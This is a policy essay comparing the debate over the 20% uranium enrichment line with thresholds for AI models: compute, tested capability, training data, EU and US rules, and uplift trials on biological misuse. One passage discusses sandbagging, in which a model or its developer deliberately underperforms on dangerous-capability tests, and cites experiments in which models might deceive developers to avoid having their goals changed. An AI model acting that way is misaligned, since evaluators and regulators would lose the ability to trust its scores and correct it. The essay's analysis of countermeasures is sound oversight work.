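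Revising these categories has been slow. The NRC began work on new security rules in 2006, including credit for dilution and updated requirements for Category II sites. In 2018 its commissioners narrowed the project to writing existing post-9/11 security orders into regulation. The staff then recommended dropping even that work because the benefit did not justify the cost. The commissioners rejected that recommendation in 2021 and asked for more analysis. In the meantime, the NRC planned to judge security at HALEU fuel plants case by case.

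### Moving research reactors below the line

Governments have also worked for decades to convert reactors to fuel enriched below 20%. The US programme to convert research reactors from HEU began in 1978. After the September 2001 attacks, fear of nuclear terrorism led the United States and Russia to work together to convert the reactors they had exported so that they ran on 19.75% enriched fuel.

In December 2025 the programme's count reached 111 reactors, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). NNSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, is the part of DOE that looks after American nuclear weapons and works to stop others from getting them. The figure is the number of reactors that stopped using HEU, including those that shut down instead of converting to another fuel.

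The latest conversion, at the Kyoto University Critical Assembly in Japan, took more than fifteen years, although the site is a small research facility with only three cores. Work started in the late 2000s, as NNSA reported when the first core was finished. That core could take a standard replacement fuel, but the other two needed a new one, which American and Japanese researchers developed with help from a Korean institute and Framatome. NNSA says the new fuel performs as well as the old one. The facility stopped operating in 2021 and was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart when NNSA announced the conversion.

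The line is just below 20%, rather than at the 3 to 5% used in power stations, partly because less enriched fuel contains a larger share of uranium-238 and can leave more plutonium behind. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, reviews the case for this line by comparing fuels from slightly enriched to weapons-grade, counting both the fresh fuel a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up in it. By this measure, the best enrichment is the one that gives a would-be proliferator the least material overall, which need not be the lowest enrichment. This is a better reason for the line than habit, but it concerns research reactors.

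### The proposal to lower the line

HALEU is now moving into power reactors. In 2018 the US nuclear industry's lobbying organisation asked the government to make more than a hundred tons available each year by the late 2020s. In 2020 Congress told DOE to share HALEU with private companies, and it has since approved billions of dollars to increase supply. By 2024 DOE and the Department of Defense were funding more than ten reactor concepts that would use HALEU. In many of these designs, a single core would hold much more of it than any research reactor does.

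Kemp and colleagues argue that this removes the justification for treating HALEU leniently. They want the government's weapons laboratories to do a new study and an independent body to check the result, because DOE is promoting the fuel. On present evidence, they would limit power reactor fuel to somewhere below 10 to 12% enrichment. They would put large holdings of richer fuel in Category I if reactors keep using it. They warn that if HALEU spreads without such restrictions, countries holding it would be "only days away from a bomb", and inspectors would have almost no time to react.

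Of the two remedies, an enrichment limit would rule out some reactors, while Category I protection would allow them with more expensive security. Several of the objections apply much more to the limit than to the added security.

### Replies from the industry and from reactor physicists

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that research reactors worldwide have used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. It credited IAEA inspections for this. It called the "days away" claim inflammatory and unsupported, and the original article does make it without showing how long each step would take. The society also argued that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be extremely difficult, and for some fuels impossible.

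The 60-year record is good evidence about research reactors. But critics of the 20% line say it worked because the quantities were small, and a record based on small quantities can't refute them. According to Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, Kemp, Lyman and their co-author Frank von Hippel made this reply in *Science* in January 2025.

The society's other main objection was that the United States should not change an international standard alone. It wanted any review to go through the IAEA. The three authors replied that international treaties make each state responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the United States had itself set the early limits on HALEU. Each side is partly right. The United States could move HALEU into Category I at its own sites, but it could not by itself change what IAEA inspectors treat as direct-use material. A stricter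 American rule would also do little about reactors that Russia or China sells abroad.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also dispute the technical case, but on policy they argue that an enrichment limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits. They accuse Kemp and colleagues of doing only half of this. Kemp and colleagues had written that a limit of 10 to 12% would let many designs proceed "with only modest economic consequences". Cosgrove and Read traced this claim to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, the smallest class of power reactor, and found nothing there that applied to other kinds.

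Cosgrove and Read expect a lower limit to affect two groups of reactors much more than others: those that use TRISO fuel and fast reactors. TRISO fuel consists of tiny uranium particles in protective coatings that withstand very high temperatures. The larger TRISO reactors could probably run on uranium enriched to less than 10%, but the smaller ones would not be viable. Fast reactors that run on uranium need it enriched to more than 12%, so their developers would have to give up or switch to plutonium. Cosgrove and Read doubt that more plutonium in commercial use would make anyone safer. They add that governments already tolerate the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel because removing that risk would mean giving up most nuclear power.

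This is a strong case against a flat limit at 12%, but a weaker one against requiring Category I protection, since a fast reactor could keep using its fuel if its owner paid for better security. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of that cost. The National Academies committee said only that it might be significant. The cost would probably be hardest on very small reactors, which have less electricity to sell for each guard they employ.

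Both replies also object that the proposed study had its conclusion written in advance. Kemp and colleagues wrote that a key outcome "should be" a new and lower limit. That was a mistake in a call for an impartial review, though it isn't a reason not to hold one. The American Nuclear Society agrees that the risks of HALEU deserve careful thought, and Cosgrove and Read call the request for a study reasonable. They accept that hardly anyone without classified information can judge how difficult a HALEU weapon would be to make.

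### Two later proposals about quantity and form

*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes a narrower remedy: an amount of HALEU above which a site would have to protect it as strictly as HEU or plutonium. Today HALEU can't reach Category I, no matter how much a site holds. Under the proposal, research reactors with small stocks could carry on much as before, while most of the planned power reactors would need stronger security. This would bring back something like the second half of the 1954 rule, except that larger holdings would be more expensive to guard instead of forbidden. The analysis relies on public information, a weakness it shares with the rest of the open debate.

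*Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* (2025), by contrast, concludes that fresh HALEU in TRISO form needs no more security than ordinary reactor fuel. It argues that a state wanting a weapon would enrich the HALEU further, and that a state able to do that could start from any uranium. This argument covers countries with enrichment plants. For thieves and countries without such plants, the conclusion depends on doubts about whether anyone could build a weapon directly from HALEU, which is the point in dispute. The National Academies committee is also more cautious about how much a fuel's chemical form can protect it. In the committee's view, a form that is hard to process can delay someone who wants to use the material and so give police more time to find it, but it cannot make the material useless.

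The committee also says that how attractive a material is depends on who wants it, because a state with laboratories and a small group of terrorists face different obstacles. A single enrichment limit has to serve for both, which helps to explain why the two sides do not address each other's arguments.

### The suspended study

For a few weeks it looked as if an independent body would examine the question. On 2 January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, said that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. In her letter, published by NNSA (2025), she noted that the article, the society's rebuttal and the authors' response had all recommended a risk evaluation by the agency. She also said that NNSA and its laboratories had regularly assessed HALEU's risks, but that their reports were largely classified.

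*Trump's "wins" on nuclear power are losses for taxpayers and public safety* (Lyman, 2025) reports that the Trump administration then suspended the study, and described its future in May of that year as uncertain. Lyman is a party to the dispute, but the suspension is a matter of fact rather than interpretation.

Spending on the fuel has continued. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found that DOE had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU production capacity, that estimates of demand vary, and that supply may fall short in the near term. In March 2026 NNSA brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility for American reactor developers. This was the largest single international shipment of uranium by NNSA's nonproliferation office. Every new plant and reactor design that assumes fuel just below 20% makes it more expensive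 to lower the limit later, even if a study were to support lowering it.

NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), which announced the shipment, describes HALEU as good for nonproliferation because it reduces the world's dependence on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. That is true when HALEU replaces HEU, as it did in Kyoto. But when a new power reactor uses HALEU instead of conventional 3 to 5% fuel, its owner moves closer to weapons material. A rule based only on enrichment treats both cases the same.

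### Designing up to the limit

Kemp and colleagues report that most reactor designers working with HALEU favour 19.75% enrichment, just under the line, because more uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design. Lyman told Maize that the fuel for Natrium, TerraPower's fast reactor, would average 18.5%, and that the Aurora microreactor from the American company Oklo would use 19.75%. This is a sensible response to the rules. Fuel at 11% and fuel at 19.75% can both be classed no higher than Category II, so once a design passes 10%, its developer gains little from staying well below 20%.

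This bunching makes any error in the line more serious. If the proper limit turned out to be 12%, nearly all HALEU reactors would use fuel above it, whereas only some would if designs were spread evenly between 5 and 20%. The 1954 cap discouraged bunching, because it allowed countries more fuel if they chose a lower enrichment.

### A legal line taken for a physical one

When the industry asked for large supplies of HALEU in 2018, few people in the field saw a problem. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to generations of nuclear professionals who had taken the 20% line for the technical boundary between uranium that works in a weapon and uranium that doesn't. The official term "indirect-use" encourages this mistake because it seems to describe what the material can do. Yet the AEC had concluded in 1954 that a large enough amount of HALEU could be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

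The 20% line has also come to mark progress toward weapons-grade uranium. *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium* notes that the IAEA treats 20% as an important stage on the way to that material, which is typically enriched above 90%, and that the figure featured prominently in commentary on Iran's nuclear programme. In that debate, the number served as a sign of how far a country had come. One number can't be the best measure of both a country's progress and the danger of a fuel stock at its current enrichment, because these are separate questions.

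J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified to Congress in 1984. Kemp and colleagues cite his testimony as confirmation that HALEU is usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment. Cosgrove and Read quote more of it and find a less definite view. Mark said that such a weapon could be imagined "on paper" but would carry severe penalties. He described HEU as "a whole area of different materials" and cautioned against "blind black and white categorisation". He was even willing to consider 50% fuel for research reactors, although the hearing was about moving them to 20%. A new line at 12% would also be a judgment about how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and after a few decades people might again mistake it for a fact of nature.

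The AEC's original method is still reasonable to copy. Its officials asked the people who understood the danger, considered the drawbacks of a stricter limit, and attached a condition to the part of the range they were unsure about. Their successors kept the number but dropped the condition, and because the reasons for the limit were secret, it was hard for outsiders to tell when they had stopped applying. A regulator can guard against this by publishing the assumptions behind a limit and naming the change that would trigger a review, such as the first site to hold more HALEU than research reactors ever did. Doing this would be at least as useful for AI models, whose thresholds may become outdated much sooner.

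## Choosing a threshold for AI models

The officials who set the American enrichment limit in 1954 had to choose a level, but they had little doubt about what to measure. No single property of an AI model works as well for setting a threshold as enrichment does for uranium. Regulators have used or proposed three substitutes: training compute, tested capability (how well a model does on tests of dangerous skills) and subject matter (in practice, the kind of data the model was trained on).

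### Three measures and four tests

A threshold for open release has to be based on something a regulator can measure before release. The measure should also track how dangerous a model is and be hard for developers to game, and a threshold set this year should still separate the right models next year. None of the three candidate measures does well on all four criteria.

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Subject matter |
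|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable before release? | Yes, roughly even before training | Yes, where a good test exists | Yes, from the developer's records |
| Tracks danger? | Loosely | Most directly | Only as a hint |
| Hard to game? | Partly, since counting rules leave room | Partly, since a developer can aim for a low score | Partly, since a developer can mix in other data |
| Ages slowly? | No | No, since tests need frequent renewal | Better than the other two |

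Regulators like to use compute mainly because it is easy to measure early. Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of data such as part of a word. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts. An inspector can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Capability tests need a finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money and wants to release it.

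### A lower line for biological models

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, based its thresholds on both compute and subject matter. The order directed the Commerce Department to define which models the government needed to know about and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department did so, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

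A developer that crossed either threshold had to report to the government but could still release its model. The report had to cover training plans, who held the weights, how the developer protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

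The order gives no reason for setting the threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. The difference makes sense only if an operation spent on genomes produces far more dangerous biological ability than one spent on general text. This is plausible, because most of a general-purpose model's training is on subjects other than biology. Danger must also rise with compute among biological models, so that regulators can safely ignore those trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. The order also assumes that sequence data matters more than writing about biology, since a chatbot trained on every virology textbook would still have been subject to the higher threshold.

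The drafters may instead have set a lower line for biological models simply because those models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, and a line at 10^26 would probably have covered none of them. In that case, the drafters were covering the largest biological models without implying that they were as dangerous as a chatbot at 10^26.

By the rule of thumb for compute, a model with 40 billion parameters, the size of Evo 2's largest version, passes the biological threshold of 10^23 operations after about 420 billion tokens but needs about 420 trillion to pass the general threshold of 10^26. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which counts as a token. That took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twenty times the biological threshold and 2% of the general one. The order would have required a developer to report Evo 2 but not a chatbot of the same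 size trained on as many tokens. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 a month after the order ended.

The same order commissioned a Homeland Security report on which types of model pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and a National Academies study that was to cover models trained on biological data. The government therefore set the threshold before it had the evidence. A threshold set this way is defensible for a reporting duty, since reports are one way to get evidence, but it would be a weak basis for forbidding a release.

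The word "primarily" also created a loophole. A developer could have added enough other data that biological sequences no longer made up most of the total, which would have qualified its model for a limit a thousand times higher. The extra training would have cost money and might have made the model worse. Diluting highly enriched uranium with natural uranium reverses part of the enrichment, but a model whose training data is diluted with extra text may keep everything it learned from the genomes.

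### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two tiers of general-purpose model and uses compute to define both. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

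In the lower tier, developers do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the model's weights and information about its design and use under a free and open-source licence. These developers still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, so some open-weight models get no exemption.

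The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them private. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to grading open models as regulators grade uranium, because open models get lighter treatment only below a threshold. The Act does not forbid publishing a model above that threshold, but the developer has to show that it has dealt with the risks, which is harder when users can remove the safeguards.

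The 10^25 compute line is also only a first filter, and officials can correct its results in either direction. A developer whose model crosses the line can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model below the line into the upper tier because of its capabilities or number of users.

The Act is weakest on narrow models. Evo 2 was trained with more than 10^23 operations, but it generates DNA instead of language, images or video, so it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model. The American order used 10^23 operations as its strictest compute threshold, while the Act uses the same figure as the threshold for its lightest tier. Most of the models that the order singled out would fall outside that tier.

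*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, get access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later.

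### The AI Diffusion Rule and its exception for published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that treated open weights in nearly the opposite way. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The bureau argued that diversion was an even greater risk for weights than for chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

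The rule set its threshold for model weights at 10^26 operations. The bureau chose compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule did not cover open-weight models at any level of compute, because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology.

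The threshold could also rise, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model, as the National Law Review explains. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence. There is a good argument for this, since guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one. But a single release could loosen the rule for every developer.

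Because the rule left out published weights, an American company could have posted a controlled model's weights on the internet without a licence or a secure data centre. To store the same weights outside a short list of low-risk countries, it would have needed either a licence or, in most countries, a data centre that met strict security rules. The rule's security guidelines for data centres state that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights" (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text). This is less odd if the aim was to stop rival states from taking models that American companies wanted to keep private. If the aim was to keep dangerous models from terrorists, the rule would have restricted storage abroad while allowing publication, which is riskier.

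The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, with a formal repeal to follow, and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not completed the steps needed to repeal the rule, which legally remained in effect. It was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

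### Where compute misleads

Lawmakers chose 10^26 as an estimate of where the next generation of frontier models would fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had identified it as the level at which models become dangerous. They discuss SB 1047, a California bill that used the same figure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Most of the bill's supporters accepted that the threshold was a rough proxy.

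The proxy began to fail that same month, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Both did well because of how OpenAI trained them and how long they could think, rather than because of a huge training run. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the California bill almost certainly would not have covered it. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

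Models of this kind do better on many tasks when they use more computing power to answer a question, and training compute does not include that computing power. This omission matters particularly for open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can limit how long it runs on a question, while anyone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they can afford.

Counting the operations has also become harder. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, about 99% of the operations took place in one long initial stage of training. By 2025, observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions that a legal definition now has to cover. If a developer uses one model to write training material for another, do those operations count? If a training run fails and has to restart, do the operations from the failed run count?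 If an AI system invents a more efficient design, does any of that system's compute count towards the model built on the design? A regulator can answer all of these, but each answer gives developers another way to stay just under the threshold.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, gives evidence about models far below the threshold. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard that averaged six tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. For each date, Puri compared the sizes of the models that beat a given score. The size needed to reach a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

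This finding is about the size of models. It shows that a person with an ordinary computer can run models of a quality that recently needed much larger machines, so it is most relevant to rules that limit the hardware people can buy. It does not show that training compute also fell tenfold, because by the rule of thumb, a developer that makes a model ten times smaller and trains it on ten times as much data uses the same number of operations. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

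Puri then estimated the computing power needed to repeat real campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. For most of the estimated range, one chip outside US export controls would be enough. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates. Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for every such campaign to succeed, but expects that they soon will be.

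Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Puri measured some ordinary workloads, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' calls and training a product recommendation system. Each needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore also stop the biologists and call centres. Reactor fuel is different because most civilian users need uranium that is far less enriched than a weapon requires.

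These results make compute a less reliable measure of danger, but it still has some use. The harms Puri simulated are serious, but they are mostly fraud and deception rather than weapons capable of mass killing. Developers attempting something at the limit of what AI can do still tend to need a great deal of compute, so a threshold can identify them, although models below it are not necessarily safe.

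A fixed compute threshold also becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, it covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, which gives regulators more to read. Meanwhile, better methods let developers build more capable models below it. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

### Thresholds based on tested capability

Regulators could instead test for the dangerous ability itself. A capability threshold would cover a small model that is good at finding flaws in software but not a large one that is good only at translation, regardless of how the developer built them. This approach is closest to the principle behind the fuel rules, because a good test estimates how much of the difficult work the model would do for its user.

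In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests and use a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The government asks companies for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they give it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not define its key term, though a definition is due by 1 August 2026. It adds that the scheme is voluntary, so it may miss models whose developers decline to take part.

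Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to get a particular result. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the line is in the right place, as with the secret studies behind the 20% line. A regulator could publish what each test is meant to detect and the level that causes concern, while keeping the questions secret.

Incomplete tests are a harder problem. A model may answer written questions about a technique well and still be little help to someone trying to carry it out, or it may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test. Puri notes that tests go out of date quickly and need skilled staff to update them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that experts still disagree about which properties would be dangerous and how to measure them. They think a main purpose of regulation at this stage is to help governments learn about such properties before they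 appear, and a rule that applies only after a model has failed a test would take effect too late to do that.

A low score may also be deliberate. Puri warns that a developer acting in bad faith could train a model to do badly on the official tests and keep the ability for later. The model itself might also do badly on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though they say researchers dispute what the results mean for ordinary use. A tester can reduce the risk by retraining a copy to do its best and checking whether the score jumps. This requires access to the weights before release.

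Even a thorough test gives only a lower limit on what an open model can do, because users may later connect it to new software tools, combine several copies or train it on specialist data. Testers therefore need to evaluate the model with the improvements a capable misuser might make, as OpenAI attempted with the retrained versions of gpt-oss. The threshold also needs a margin for improvements testers can't foresee. The size of that margin is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that no one will improve the model after release.

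### Matching the measure to the class

Compute is a good way to choose which frontier models to test, but whether their weights can be published should depend on capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies rather than models, for example by annual spending on AI research, so that a developer could not escape scrutiny by making one model small. That rule would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it. A regulator could use both triggers, and could commit to a review whenever a model below the compute threshold matched those above it on a dangerous skill.

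Narrow models need a threshold based on the subject of their training data. Compute thresholds meant for chatbots will miss most of these models, and tests written for chatbots cannot assess a model that produces only DNA sequences. The 2023 order rightly combined a category of data with a lower compute threshold that exempted small academic projects. But its category was too broad, because it would have treated a model trained on crop genomes the same as one trained on viruses that infect people. A narrower category would burden fewer researchers. Specialists would still need to test what a model can do, because its training data gives only an indication of what it has learned, and users can later train it on data the developer left out.

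Low-capability models are the hardest to sort by their own properties. Compute is a poor guide to their risks, there are too many for governments to test one by one, and Puri's comparison suggests that no limit on computing power separates fraud from ordinary business. The sensible default is to let developers release them and run their own short, standard test for the few most serious dangers. The results are most useful when compared with those of models that anyone can already download. The AI Diffusion Rule applied this idea crudely by letting its threshold rise with the best published model. If a model does no better than those already available on any dangerous task, someone seeking to misuse AI has little reason to choose it, whatever its absolute score.

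## Measuring what an open release adds for a misuser

A regulator deciding on a release needs to know what it would change for people who might misuse the model, and a test score measures only the model itself. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. A weaker model can pose more marginal risk than a stronger one if it is the first of its kind that people can modify and run in private.

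### One person, three sets of tools

Measuring marginal risk directly would mean watching the same person attempt the same task three times: with ordinary sources such as search engines and textbooks, with the AI models already available, and with the new model. Suppose the chance of success is 2% with ordinary sources, 5% with existing models and 6% with the new one. The new model adds four percentage points over ordinary sources, but existing models already provide three of them, so withholding the new one would reduce the chance of success by only one point.

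A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually give similar groups of people different tools and compare the results. Few studies compare a model with both the internet and the other models a misuser could turn to. Most use only the internet comparison, which measures uplift.

It is also hard to decide which existing models an open release should be compared with, because a closed model belongs in the comparison only to the extent that a misuser can get dangerous help from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices the leading models of mid-2025, and nearly 90% of those with access gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give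 novices meaningful help with biological weapons. If those safeguards work, a misuser gets less help from closed models, so an open model of the same ability poses a greater marginal risk.

### How small steps add up

Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases raises a misuser's chance of success by 10% over its previous level, the chance grows about 2.6-fold, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the paper that supported OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, warns that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any single large jump, and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

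The American export rule of 1954 avoided this problem for fuel enriched to between 10 and 20% by capping each country's total. An official who looked at each shipment alone could have approved any number of small ones. The equivalent for AI is a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with the internet and no AI, or with the models available on a chosen date. A regulator could then ask how much all releases together have added to what people could do at that baseline.

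A limit on the total help that open models give misusers would be hard on the developer that reached it, since rivals' earlier releases may have added more without penalty. The limit would also have to be lower than the level officials fear, because refusing the release that would cross it leaves earlier models in circulation, and people will keep finding better ways to use them.

### Trials with human participants

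*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the first trials, which found little uplift. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using language models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Anthropic reported a larger effect in 2025, when participants did 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, but each group had only eight to ten people.

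Later trials used newer models, and some of the trials were much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, ran the largest planning study. The AI company Reflection AI included a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model.

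| Trial | Task | Participants | Comparison | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 153 novices | AI and internet against internet alone | Mid-2025, closed | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 57 novices | AI against internet alone | Mostly mid-2025, closed | About 17% against 5% accuracy |
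| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans for four kinds of weapon | 527 non-experts | AI against internet alone | One frontier model before release | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection AI | Written plan for a biological weapon | 20 novices | One open model against another | Beam and Kimi K3, 2026 | Median score of zero in both groups |

Only the Active Site trial took place in a laboratory. Its participants worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. These models were closed, but they ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open models. The assessors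 did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they stopped. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate of those without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

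The trial's designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but the trial would probably have missed a moderate one.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

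AI helped on every test except a long virology problem. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. A mistake in the instructions makes that result less reliable. If Zhang and colleagues are right, though, models help novices partly by finding and assembling published knowledge, which a misuser could also do more slowly by other means.

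*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the difference between these two trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Test scores had suggested otherwise. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

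Hands-on work was therefore still a barrier for novices in mid-2025. It is the nearest counterpart in these trials to the enrichment that someone holding reactor fuel would still have to do. The work was also easier in the trial than it would be for a misuser, because Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project.

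Gupta and colleagues tested planning instead. Participants could not have a degree in the relevant science but, except in the nuclear part, had to know a little of it. Some planned with the internet alone, some used the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

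Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then retrained the model and updated its content filter. In a second round of testing, the uplift fell below the threshold. A published model would have lost the filter and kept the protection from retraining only until someone trained it further.

The double requirement guards against false alarms, but it can miss a model that helps at only one stage. In the chemical part of the study, the model improved the non-scientific side of plans that people had already written. The improvement was nearly large enough to meet the standard, but the study recorded no material uplift. A regulator using this method would need to decide whether help with revising a plan is enough to cause concern by itself.

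### What an old result says about a new model

Hong et al. and Zhang et al. tested models that are now well over a year old. A positive result remains useful for longer than a null one. If novices gained from the models of 2025, they will probably gain at least as much from better models that answer as freely, so the earlier result is a rough minimum for the gain from those models. A null result sets no maximum on the gain from later models, because it shows only that particular people did not gain measurably from particular models in the time they had.

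Hong and colleagues similarly say that their own trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants struggled most with assembling DNA, partly because the models often got sequences wrong. Newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such errors, and people are becoming more practised at using AI. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so better models may not help much where the difficulty lies in manual skill.

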